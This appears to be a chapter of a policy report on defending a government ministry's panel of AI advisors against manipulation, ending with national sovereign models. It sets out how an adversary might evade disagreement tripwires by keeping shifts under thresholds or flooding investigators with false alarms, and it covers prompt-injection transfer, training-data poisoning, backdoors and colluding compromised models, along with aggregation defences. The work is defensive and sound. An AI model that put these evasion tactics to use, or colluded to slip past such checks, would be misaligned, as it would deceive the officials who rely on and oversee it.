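If every advisor consistently gives the same false answer, only evidence from outside the models can expose it. Officials could check a random sample of unanimous answers by telephoning the border or consulting their own records. Suppose they check 5% of these answers each week and always recognize a false answer when they check it. If an adversary is falsifying 10 answers a week, officials have a 40% chance of finding at least one in the first week and an 87% chance within four weeks. A single false answer would go unchecked 95% of the time, so officials should check a much larger share of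 the answers on subjects that an adversary cares about.

### Staying within the normal range

An adversary who can reach only one advisor can change that advisor's answers without setting off the tripwire, as long as the gap between advisors stays below the threshold. Suppose advisors A and C estimate each week how likely the crossing is to close within a month, and A's estimate is normally about 10 percentage points below C's. The tripwire goes off when the gap exceeds 30 points. If the adversary lowers A's estimate by another 15 points, the gap widens to about 25 and the tripwire doesn't go off.

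Such a shift matters most near a decision threshold. If the ministry diverts its lorries once the average of the two estimates passes 50%, lowering A's estimate by 15 points brings an average of 55% down to 47.5%, and the ministry does not divert the lorries. Officials should treat an average that close to the threshold as undecided and investigate, whether or not the tripwire has gone off.

Engineers have the same problem with industrial plants, where an attacker can falsify sensor readings but keep each one within the alarm limit. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, calculated how far an undetected attacker could push such a system. They compared an alarm that judges each reading alone with one that adds up deviations over time, and found an advantage in adding them up. The ministry could do the same by keeping a running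 score:

new score = max(0, old score + this week's gap − allowance)

If the allowance is 15 and the alarm goes off at any score above 40, the normal gap of 10 keeps the score at zero, while a gap of 25 adds 10 points a week and sets off the alarm in the fifth week. An adversary who knows the allowance can stay hidden by holding the gap at 15, but can then lower A's estimate by only 5 points. Under the simple tripwire, a shift of 20 points would have gone unnoticed.

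The running score is little use against an adversary who needs only one wrong answer, in the week before the closure. A lower threshold would leave less room for that but cause more false alarms. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) cites earlier work by Urbina and colleagues on this trade-off, and proposes switching between thresholds so that the adversary can't be sure how large a shift will go undetected.

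### Wearing out the investigators

An adversary can also leave the tripwire working and overload the people who respond to it with false alarms. The ministry in the earlier example already had 200 alarms a week, nearly all of them false. If its staff can investigate 50, chosen at random, a real case has a 25% chance of being investigated. An adversary who makes one advisor disagree on another 200 harmless questions a week, about customs forms or opening hours, cuts that chance to 12.5%.

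Kalai and colleagues propose a procedure that withholds an answer when models agree too little. It has a similar weakness, because a single hostile model can make it withhold every answer when it relies on only one model being safe.

People also pay less attention to each alarm as the number grows. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers of a coding assistant that asks permission before it runs a command. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous one. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% when it came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The exact rates may not apply to officials, because testers on a mock project have less to lose and Anthropic published the figures to promote an automated replacement for the permission requests.

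Hospitals have the same trouble with software that warns of dangerous drug combinations. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study in which staff overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings, with a median of 87%. Many overrides were probably correct. At one hospital, staff received 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital then adopted stricter criteria, which cut alerts by 75%.

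A false alarm can discredit the next warning. Brookings' *Enigma*, a history of Israel's intelligence failure in 1973, describes how a highly placed Egyptian source warned in April that war would begin in mid-May. Israeli military intelligence considered an attack very unlikely, and none came. On 3 October, with Egyptian and Syrian forces massing, military intelligence's head of research told the prime minister that the Egyptian build-up was an exercise and reminded her that his service had been right in May. Egypt and Syria attacked three days later. The May scare may not have been a deception, and Brookings blames the failure mainly on a fixed belief that the Arab states would not start a war they expected to lose. But an adversary could create such a scare on purpose.

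The best response is to rank alarms by how much harm a wrong answer would do, so that trivial disagreements never compete with serious ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that hospitals have been able to use tiered alerts and require staff to justify dismissing a serious one, though the evidence comes only from single-site studies. The ministry could also slip known false answers into the queue, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, to measure whether investigators still catch them. Simply raising the alarm threshold would be a mistake because it would give the adversary more room for small shifts.

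### Letting one advisor influence the others

After the 1973 war, an Israeli inquiry recommended that three organisations assess the evidence separately. Brookings notes that intelligence officers and politicians nevertheless formed another mistaken consensus before the invasion of Lebanon in 1982. AI advisors can also agree on a wrong answer if they read one another's answers before they commit to one. An adversary then needs to control only one advisor, if the others follow it.

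Experiments differ widely on how often models follow a wrong majority. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked four open models factual questions that each had already answered correctly, then showed them three scripted answers that all made the same mistake. The models adopted the mistake between 8% and 90% of the time. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models seven wrong answers and found that they followed the majority 13.3% of the time on average. Telling a model that the majority came from a different model family lowered this to 6.9%, which slightly supports using models from different developers.

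A single wrong answer had much less effect, changing between 0% and 10% of answers in Ni and Zou's test. An adversary who controls only advisor A would therefore usually fail to change B's and C's answers. The risk is higher with larger panels, or if the advisors answer in turn and A persuades B before C reads both their answers.

One honest dissenter does little to break a wrong majority once it has formed. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the answers of four others. When all four were wrong, GPT-4o was right 5.6% of the time. This rose to 14.0% when one of the four was correct and 61.2% when two were. Soffer and colleagues found that a correct ally could even make models more likely to follow the majority. Models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time, and this rose to 21.4% when someone from another group gave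 the right answer.

The ministry can prevent all this by recording each advisor's answer before any advisor sees another's, and running the tripwire on those first answers. It would lose little by skipping the discussion altogether. Hao and colleagues compared a round of discussion among five copies of GPT-4o with a round in which each copy reconsidered alone. The majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both cases, and the discussion used 57% more text. On disputed questions, 37% of answers changed even without discussion, so a change is weak evidence that one advisor influenced another.

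If officials do want a discussion, they should keep showing each advisor its own first answer. When Ni and Zou hid a model's earlier answer, it gave in 89% of the time, up from 8%. Asking models to reason before answering also helps. In Soffer and colleagues' test, it roughly halved the average rate, to 6.7%.

Advisors can also read one another's work by accident. If an official drafts a briefing with A's help and files it among the ministry's cables, C may later retrieve it and treat it as evidence. Officials should keep AI-written documents out of the collection C searches.

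### Inputs that mislead many models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that strings of text tuned to make open models break their safety rules often worked on commercial models too. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues that changes to the text tend to carry over between models, while changes tuned to one model's internal activity mostly do not. Altered images also seem to carry over poorly. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), images tuned against one model lowered the AUROC of that model's confidence by 0.44 to 0.76, but any other model's by at most 0.05.

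The largest test of current models used instructions hidden in the emails, files and web pages that an AI agent reads. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then tried a selection of the successful attacks on every model.

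Attacks that had beaten the most resistant model worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten a weak model, Qwen3 VL, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An adversary who can get past the ministry's most resistant advisor can often get past the rest with the same text, so adding weaker advisors gives only partial protection. Attacks may transfer less often in practice, because contestants could adapt a trick that had worked on one model to another. They also saw the agent's whole conversation, which a real attacker rarely would.

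A later test suggests that some newer models resist attacks much better. An outside firm hired by Anthropic used attacks tuned on Claude Opus 4.7. When the models had no extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks transferred better to a competitor's model than to newer models from the same developer, whereas *AnchorRep* (2026) found that attacks on older open models transferred more within model families than between them.

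These attacks tried to make agents take harmful actions, such as marking an urgent email as read, so they don't show how often one hidden passage would make several advisors give the same false answer about a border crossing. The defence is similar in either case. Dziemian and colleagues recommend isolating untrusted text and limiting what an agent can do, instead of relying on the model to resist. The ministry should also include at least one highly resistant model and one advisor that never reads outside documents.

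### What each method demands of the adversary

Nobody has measured what it would cost to use these methods against a real government. The table gives rough judgements based on the access each method needs.

| Method | What the adversary must know | Cost | Traces outside the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering through a shared channel | Which channel the advisors share | Low for web pages, high for a vendor or a closed document store | Published pages, or a vendor's or ministry's access records |
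| Small shifts | How much the advisors normally differ, and the threshold | Moderate, with fine control of one advisor for weeks | Few, beyond whatever gave the adversary control |
| Harmless disagreements | Roughly what sets off the tripwire | Low, since crude influence on one advisor is enough | A sudden rise in the ministry's own alarm log |
| Influence between advisors | That the advisors read one another's answers | Low once one advisor is under control | Saved first answers and discussion records |
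| Widely misleading inputs | Roughly which models the ministry uses | High against a resistant model, then little more for each further model | The altered text in whatever the advisors read |

Planted web pages are probably the most likely choice, because the adversary doesn't need to know which models the ministry uses or how it compares them. They also leave the most public evidence, but the neighbour's service can delete them once the crossing has shut, so the ministry should save a copy of every page its advisors read. Small shifts are the hardest to trace afterwards, but they depend on figures that only the ministry has. It should therefore guard its thresholds and disagreement records as closely as the briefings.

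## Rules for combining answers when some models may be compromised

The ministry needs a rule for turning its advisors' answers into a decision. The rule determines how many advisors an adversary has to control to manipulate that decision. A "sound" advisor here is one that no adversary has manipulated, although it can still make mistakes.

The simplest rule is to follow the model with the best record. This often works well when nobody is attacking, because when models vote, the weaker ones can overrule a strong one. But it fails if the chosen model is compromised, and an adversary can look up which model ranks highest. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a random-number generator that NIST adopted as a standard. It later turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the US National Security Agency.

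Alternatively, the ministry can act on an answer only if enough advisors agree, and otherwise refer the question to its staff. Suppose it has five advisors and the uncompromised ones all answer correctly. The table shows how many advisors an adversary must control.

| Advisors that must agree | To get a false answer accepted | To block the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three (majority) | 3 | 3 |
| Four | 4 | 2 |
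| Five (unanimity) | 5 | 1 |

A majority vote among five advisors needs three sound ones. If the vote must be unanimous, one sound advisor is enough to block a false answer, but the ministry gets an answer only if all five are sound. A blocked answer about the border crossing means an investigation, while a false one could strand the ministry's lorries. Requiring four votes is therefore sensible if the ministry has the staff to investigate disagreements.

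These counts are optimistic because uncompromised advisors can make the same mistake. If two of them misread a customs notice, the adversary needs to control only one more to win a majority. Better aggregation is unlikely to solve this, since Kohli found that it recovered little of the accuracy a panel lost through shared errors.

For numerical estimates, the ministry can take the median, the middle value when the estimates are in order. Suppose two sound advisors put the chance of a closure at 60% and 70%, and a compromised one gives 0%. The average is 43%, below the 50% at which the ministry diverts its lorries, but the median is 60%. As long as most advisors are sound, the median stays within the range of the sound estimates. The adversary can still move the median within that range. If the sound estimates were 40% and 70%, the compromised advisor could bring the median down to 40% and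 stop the diversion.

Computer scientists say a component has a Byzantine fault when it may behave in any way, including maliciously. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan by exchanging messages, although some of them are traitors. The paper showed that the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third of the generals are traitors. With three generals, a traitor can tell one colleague "attack" and the other "retreat", and when the two loyal generals compare the messages they received, neither can work out who lied.

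The ministry has an easier problem because every advisor reports directly to the same officials, so a simple majority of sound advisors can be enough. But sound AI advisors often disagree, which makes their answers harder to combine. Many Byzantine-tolerant computer systems avoid this difficulty because they run copies of one program, so all the working copies give identical output.

### Consensus sampling

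Kalai and colleagues' procedure, consensus sampling, allows for such differences by using the probability that each model gives to an answer. The user chooses three numbers: how many models to consult (k), how many of them to rely on being safe (s), and how many attempts to allow (R). The procedure then works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write an answer.
2. Find the probability that each of the k models would have given that answer.
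3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k.
4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After R rejections, give no answer.

An answer will almost always be rejected if only one model gives it a high probability. Suppose the ministry consults three models and relies on two being safe. It asks whether the crossing will close to all traffic, close only to lorries or stay open. The third model is compromised and always answers "open".

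| Answer | Sound model 1 | Sound model 2 | Compromised model | Average of the two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed to all | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 69% |
| Closed to lorries | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 64% |
| Open | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0% |

The procedure never returns "open". In each round it returns "closed to all" with probability 0.30 and "closed to lorries" with probability 0.15, which leaves a 0.55 probability of rejection. The probability of five rejections in a row is 0.55^5, or about 5%.

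The safety guarantee follows from the acceptance rule. The chance that a round produces a given answer is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance cancels the average of all k and leaves the average of the s smallest probabilities. That cannot be more than the average over any s models, including the s safest. Over R rounds, therefore,

chance of an unsafe answer ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

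If the two sound models each had a 0.1% chance of saying "open", five rounds would carry a risk of at most 0.5%. Allowing more rounds reduces abstention but raises the limit on risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method achieves both less abstention and lower risk in the worst case. Nobody has to define in advance what makes an answer unsafe.

The guarantee fails if the ministry overestimates how many models are safe. Suppose a second model also always outputs "open". The two smallest probabilities for each kind of closure are then zero, so the procedure can only return "open", which it does within five rounds 97% of the time. Assuming that only one model is safe would prevent this, but in this example the procedure would then never give an answer.

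A single compromised model can also influence the choice between answers that the sound models rate as plausible. If it always outputs "closed to lorries" instead of "open", that answer's share of the results rises from 33% to 54%. This could benefit an adversary that wanted the ministry to keep sending passenger coaches.

The method also relies on knowing each model's real probabilities. Suppose the sound models each give "open" a 1% chance, and the compromised model always outputs "open" but its reported probability is only 0.1%. The chance of accepting "open" then rises from 3% to 79%. A ministry could avoid relying on reported probabilities by asking each model the same short question many times and counting the answers.

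Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images. Two sources produced ordinary pictures, and a third hid an invisible credit-card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned such a picture in 30 trials, and with four rounds it always produced a picture. But both ordinary sources were the same image model, so they agreed far more closely than models from different developers would.

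### Why long advice rarely passes

Consensus sampling can return an answer only if the sound models give some of the same answers. Their overlap is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of the two probabilities they assign to each answer. In the border example, it is 0.6 for "closed to all" plus 0.3 for "closed to lorries", or 0.9. When two of the three models are sound, the probability that a round succeeds is at least half the overlap. Half of 0.9 is the 45% calculated above.

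For longer text, the overlap can almost disappear even when the models agree on the substance. Suppose two models would write the same briefing except at 100 points, where each model chooses between two equally good phrasings, independently at each point. One model picks the first phrasing 70% of the time and the other 30%. Their overlap is 60% at any single point but below 1 in 5,000 over the whole briefing, so the procedure would almost always abstain.

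Real models may do somewhat better, because a model that starts with one style tends to keep to it. But Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which even models trained by the same method had little overlap. Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small, trusted model write the answer using short hints from large models. More simply, the ministry could ask for a date, a "yes" or "no", or a choice from a fixed list. It could check the main conclusion of a briefing this way, but not the reasoning or emphasis of the rest.

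### Reliable consensus sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for abstaining too often and for being vulnerable to collusion. Compromised models can assign very low probabilities to honest answers, which makes those answers less likely to be accepted. The paper proposes an alternative, reliable consensus sampling, which always returns an answer. It records rejected answers and, if every round fails, shortlists those that had the best chance of acceptance. It then picks the one with the highest combined probability from the k−s models that assign it the highest probabilities.

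The paper compares the methods using simulated compromised models and reports how often the final answer came from a safe model and how often there was no answer. In the remaining cases, the answer must have come from a compromised model.

| Situation | Method | From a safe model | From a compromised model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority compromised | Consensus sampling | 20% | 8% | 72% |
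| Minority compromised | Reliable consensus sampling | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Compromised models collude | Consensus sampling | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Compromised models collude | Reliable consensus sampling | 68% | 32% | 0% |

The new method is far more useful than consensus sampling to someone who must have an answer, and a larger share of its answers come from safe models. But it also returns about twice as many answers from compromised models. A ministry that can refer questions to its staff may prefer consensus sampling, which abstains more often. When models collude, however, most of the few answers consensus sampling gives come from compromised models.

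The border example shows how the last step can go wrong. With three models, two of them assumed safe, that step picks the shortlisted answer that receives the highest probability from any single model. The compromised model gives "open" a probability of 100%, so "open" wins whenever it reaches the shortlist. This would happen in roughly 2–3% of cases, depending on how the procedure counts repeated answers, whereas consensus sampling would never return "open".

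The paper also proposes that when an answer turns out to be unsafe, the system should stop giving similar tasks to the model that assigned that answer the highest probability. In the simulations, about 90% of the models flagged this way were compromised. The ministry could do something similar once it knows whether the crossing closed, though an uncompromised model could also get one answer wrong.

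### Voting among models trained on separate data

The rules so far cover how many compromised models a ministry can tolerate, but not how much poisoned data it takes to compromise them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) connects the two for a developer who controls the training. The developer divides the training data into slices that share no documents, trains a separate model on each slice and has the models vote. A fixed formula assigns each document to a slice based only on its content, so an attacker cannot move existing documents to other slices by adding new ones.

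A poisoned document can then affect only one model and change only one vote. Each changed vote takes one from the leader and can give one to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two:

poisoned documents tolerated = (votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

If 50 models vote 38 to 12, changing 13 votes would produce a 25–25 tie. The result therefore survives 13 poisoned documents if the tie-breaking rule favours the original winner, but only 12 if it favours the runner-up. Altering an existing document counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one document and adding another.

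The guarantee also covers backdoors that an attacker plants through the training data, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that the method comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if the paper's unproven conjecture is true.

However, the guarantee is stated in terms of documents, and one campaign can plant many. An exact copy of a planted page would go to the same slice as the original, but changing one comma could send it to another. If copies land at random and each is enough to change a model's vote, about 23 slightly different copies, which an adversary could publish in an afternoon, would on average reach the 14 slices needed to overturn a 38–12 vote. The guarantee also fails if the developer lets the same document into many slices, because a single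 planted page could then change 14 votes.

The guarantee covers the worst case. In practice, an attacker would probably need many more copies, since even Souly and colleagues' simple backdoor took about 250 documents.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on image classifiers, where splitting the training data into more slices made each model less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 50 models voting together were right 70% of the time, and their vote on half of the test images could withstand nine poisoned training images. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56% and the number of poisoned images tolerated fell to five. The number tolerated can never exceed half the number of models.

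The method worked much better when the attacker could change only the labels on the images. All the models could then learn from the same unlabelled images, with only the labels divided among them. A vote among 1,000 such models was right 89% of the time, and for half of the test images it would have stayed right despite 392 false labels. A developer who trusted its pretraining text might similarly train several versions of a model on separate sets of preference ratings, but nobody has shown that this would work for language models.

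A ministry cannot get this guarantee by buying commercial models, because their training data overlaps and the same planted page could be in every model's data. Even if three advisors had separate training data, one poisoned document could overturn a 2–1 vote, and two could overturn a 3–0 vote. To provide stronger protection, a developer would have to train dozens of separate models, each on a fraction of the data.

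### Answering from each document separately

Retrieved documents are much easier to separate than training data, because the ministry can decide how its advisors read them. An ordinary advisor reads all the documents together, so one forged report can influence how it interprets the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question separately from each document and the system then combines the answers.

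For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote. If one of ten documents is forged, the answers from the other nine don't change. An answer that leads by at least two votes among those nine will win, whatever the forged document contains.

Free text is harder to combine, because "the crossing closes on Thursday" and "no traffic from Thursday" share few words. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each one and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the documents. If six answers mention "Thursday" and only the one based on the forged report mentions "open", "open" is discarded. In another version, the system adds up the probabilities that the answers give to each possible next token. No probability can exceed 1, so a single forged document has limited influence.

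Xiang and colleagues tested these methods with ten documents, one of them forged. RobustRAG was guaranteed to answer about 70% of multiple-choice questions correctly, whatever the forged document contained. For short written answers, the figure was 26–38%. The system did better than these minimums against real attacks. On short-answer questions, the attacks made an ordinary system give the attacker's answer 37–97% of the time, compared with at most 15% for RobustRAG. Guaranteed accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten documents were forged.

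*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) later tested RobustRAG with newer models and found that attacks using a single poisoned document succeeded between 3% and 40% of the time. The rates were highest on questions that require combining facts from several documents, which is difficult for a system that reads each document alone. An advisor might need to combine facts this way if one notice announced the closure and another gave the date.

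Several newer systems try to keep more of the documents' content. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each document separately, then uses a second model to find contradictions between the answers. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not conflict, and the main model reads that set in full. When asked to write short biographies, one small model scored 73 out of 100 with this method and 56 with RobustRAG. With a malicious document ranked first, the scores were 71 and 53.

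If two sets are equally large, ReliabilityRAG selects the one with the higher-ranked search results, on the assumption that attackers struggle to reach the top. This is reasonable for popular subjects, but in a data void the neighbour's pages may be the top results. The mathematical guarantee applies when at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and the second model rarely misjudges a contradiction.

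Two other systems look for agreement in numerical representations of the documents' meaning. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small groups of documents and chooses a group close to most of the others. When a fifth of the documents were poisoned, the poisoning succeeded only 1% of the time on one dataset. But this method needs most of the groups to be clean, which is stricter than needing most of the documents to be clean. For example, ten documents form 45 pairs. If two documents are poisoned, 28 pairs are clean, but if three are poisoned, only 21 pairs are clean, which is less than half.

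RAGSentinel measures how each document changes a separate model's internal activity, and removes the outliers. With one poisoned document in ten, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time. But the filter removes useful documents too. On one dataset, it cut a Llama model's accuracy from 86% to 72% when there was no attack. With four or more poisoned documents, the attacker's answer became more common than the right one.

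All these systems need honest, relevant documents to outnumber the planted ones, and irrelevant pages do not help. If a search on the border crossing returns seven unrelated pages, two planted ones and one genuine customs notice, processing each document separately will produce a 2–1 vote for the falsehood. The ministry should also group documents that rest on one source, such as the embassy cable and the three reports that repeat it, so that it does not count one misled diplomat's claim four times.

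## National models trained on curated national data

Every rule for combining answers relies on some advisors being sound, and a government may hope to guarantee at least one sound advisor by building its own. A sovereign model is one that a state builds or commissions under its own control, often using national data. If the transport ministry had a model trained only on archives that the neighbour's intelligence service cannot write to, that model might still interpret a customs notice correctly after a campaign had fooled every commercial advisor.

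### Why governments want their own models

Switzerland's Apertus, released in September 2025, is a well-documented example. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre, and the Swiss Confederation helped pay for it, according to USI's *Apertus* (2025). The Swiss AI Initiative's project website, *Apertus*, describes the model as "for Sovereign AI".

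One reason to build such a model is that commercial models often handle small languages inefficiently. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) trained a small Tamil model, which they describe in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 needs 9.44 tokens for an average Tamil word, while their model needs 1.55, so Qwen2.5 can read only about a sixth as much Tamil at once. Apertus's developers took about 40% of their training text from languages other than English. They also wrote nearly 47,000 training examples for Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers.

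Governments also want to keep confidential documents away from foreign companies. The canton of Ticino runs Apertus in its own translation service for this reason, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Others worry about losing access to foreign models. In an interview with the software company ti&m, a member of the Apertus team recommended the model to organisations that do not want to rely on American or Chinese providers. However, a national model can still depend on foreign hardware. SATW's *Compliant by design* notes that Apertus needed more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, which Switzerland was lucky to have bought before the United States restricted exports. SATW also values the project for training specialists, since few students anywhere get to work on a modern AI model.

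None of these aims is protection against manipulation. Running a model on a government's own computers can keep data confidential, but the model can still repeat a planted falsehood. Control over the model does help a defender in some ways. If the ministry keeps its own copy, no outside company can change the model overnight, so a sudden shift in its answers must come from its sources, its settings or someone inside the ministry. Officials can also read the model's parameters and token probabilities, which consensus sampling and several backdoor-detection methods require. Apertus splits text into tokens almost exactly as Mistral's Nemo model does, because its developers adapted Nemo's vocabulary, so one of the two might serve as CleanGen's reference model for the other.

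### How national the models are

Sovereign programmes differ in how much of the model they build themselves. The Apertus team trained its model from scratch, starting from random parameters instead of another developer's finished model. Kumaresan and colleagues list two Indian developers that did the same. One is Sarvam, a company the Indian government chose to build a national model, and the other is BharatGen, a government-funded consortium. Sarvam's models have 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, BharatGen's Param2 has 17 billion, and both developers' models cover all 22 of India's scheduled languages.

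Singapore's SEA-LION project adapts other developers' models to Southeast Asian languages, and one of its versions is based on Apertus. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, quotes Leslie Teo of AI Singapore as saying that the team chose Apertus because it could find out exactly what data went into the model. This is a good reason to choose a base model, but a ministry that used both Apertus and this version of SEA-LION would be consulting two governments' models with largely the same pretraining text.

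The text used to train Apertus is not especially Swiss. In the developers' technical report, *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) write that they compiled the pretraining corpus "solely from web data". By their figures, versions of FineWeb made up about 97% of the text in the first and longest stage of training. In the last stage, when developers usually add their best material, versions of FineWeb and DCLM still made up about 87%. Both datasets come from Common Crawl, so a planted page could reach Apertus the same way it reaches many other models.

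The Apertus team collected 6.8 billion tokens of Swiss material, including court decisions, parliamentary proceedings and Romansh texts, but left it out of pretraining to keep the model as neutral as possible. If the team had included the material once, it would have made up about one in every 2,200 pretraining tokens. Apertus probably still learned from some of the same Swiss websites, because the team took the collection's web pages from FineWeb-2, which it also used for pretraining.

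Respecting copyright may also have made the corpus less reliable. Hernández-Cano and colleagues removed the pages of any large website that blocked at least one of 11 named AI crawlers in January 2025, including copies that Common Crawl had made as early as 2013. This removed only about 8% of their English text and 4% of the text in other languages. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that reliable news outlets block OpenAI's crawler far more often than unreliable ones do, so the rule probably removed many of the best news sites and very few propaganda sites.

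Other countries' models played an even larger part in post-training. The table shows where the main components of the first version came from.

| Component of Apertus | Origin |
|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia (United States), in a Swiss public computing centre |
| Token vocabulary | Adapted from a model by Mistral (France) |
| Pretraining text | Mostly filtered versions of Common Crawl |
| Answers for preference training | Two Llama models (United States), three Qwen models (China) and Apertus itself |
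| Scores for ordinary answers | A reward model based on Llama |
| Scores for answers on controversial subjects | A Qwen model applying a Swiss charter |

The last row matters most for political advice. The team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 principles, based partly on constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus. In its survey of 163 Swiss residents, an average of 97% of those with an opinion agreed with each principle. The team then used Qwen3-32B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, to pick out controversial training questions and score answers to them from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the charter. The survey did not measure support for Qwen's interpretation of the principles. If Qwen were biased in favour of some country, its scores could have passed the bias on to Apertus, though there is no evidence that this happened.

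The team also deleted examples that named other AI companies, so that Apertus would not identify itself as one of their models. This might not stop it from picking up those models' opinions, since similar filtering failed in Draganov and colleagues' experiments.

Kumaresan and colleagues' Tamil model depends on a foreign model in a similar way. They trained it from scratch, but Google's Gemma 4 generated most of the replies used in its post-training. For a small team, another company's model is the cheapest source of good example answers. A ministry that wants an independent advisor should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model from scratch and which people or models wrote and scored the post-training answers.

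Governments have so far given Apertus modest tasks. In Ticino, the migration office benefits most from the translation service. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested Apertus in a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city, but has not used it in any client project. Neither EPFL's announcement nor Ibrahim's review of the model's first year mentions an office that uses it for policy advice.

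### Strength against independence

A researcher at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, narrowed the gap. Liip found that it gave more useful answers and was more likely to decline to answer when it lacked information. But it still lagged behind commercial models in faithfulness (how far the sources support every part of an answer), which is a serious weakness in an advisor that reads customs notices.

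The size of the gap depends on the task. On six tests of general language understanding, the 70-billion-parameter version averaged 67.5%, compared with 67.3% for a Llama model of the same size and 69.8% for a slightly larger Qwen model. It was much further behind in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

Some of the weakness comes from the rules that make Apertus lawful and open. When the developers removed post-training data with restrictive licences, a smaller version's average score over 13 tests fell by about 6%. On one strictly marked version of a general-knowledge exam, its score fell from 51% to 25%. EPFL quotes one of the project's leaders as saying that Apertus is not meant to compete with companies' best models.

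Suppose the ministry already has a frontier model, one of the strongest available, which is wrong on 5% of questions. It can add a second frontier model, whose errors are closely correlated with the first one's, or a national model that makes more mistakes but different ones. The table applies the false-agreement formula to these and two other cases. The figures are illustrative and count every answer as either right or wrong.

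| Second advisor | Its error rate | Error correlation ρ | Both wrong | Advisors disagree | Disagreements in which the first model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another frontier model | 5% | 0.5 | 2.6% | 4.8% | 50% |
| National model | 20% | 0.15 | 2.3% | 20% | 13% |
| National model with more shared training | 20% | 0.26 | 3.3% | 18% | 9% |
| Stronger national model | 10% | 0.15 | 1.5% | 12% | 29% |

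On 1,000 questions, the first model makes 50 mistakes. The second frontier model exposes about 24 of them and the national model about 27. Officials have to review 204 disagreements instead of 48 to find those three extra mistakes, and the national model is the one that is wrong in 177 of the 204. They would probably soon learn to ignore the national model.

Even this small gain assumes an optimistically low correlation. With an error rate of 20%, the national model leaves fewer shared errors than the second frontier model only if ρ is below about 0.19. In the studies described earlier, the average for models from different families ranged from 0.26 to 0.46. The third row uses 0.26, which makes the national model the worse choice on both counts. Weak models tend to make less similar mistakes, so 0.15 is possible, but the correlation might not be that low for a national model that learned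 from FineWeb and Qwen.

The last row suggests that making a national model more accurate helps more than making it more different from the other models. Halving its error rate from 20% to 10% cuts shared errors by about a third and disagreements by two-fifths. The model does not need to be this accurate on every subject, because the ministry can consult it only where it is strong, such as on national law or in a regional language.

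A national model can help more than a second frontier model against deliberate manipulation. Suppose the neighbour's campaign fools both frontier models about the border crossing but cannot reach the national model. Comparing the two frontier models would not reveal the manipulation, but the national model would still give the right answer 80% of the time. However, it would also disagree with the frontier models on about 20% of ordinary questions, so nearly all its alarms would be false, as with the tripwire described earlier. The ministry should therefore consult it mainly on subjects that an adversary has a reason to target.

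### The case for curated archives, and against them

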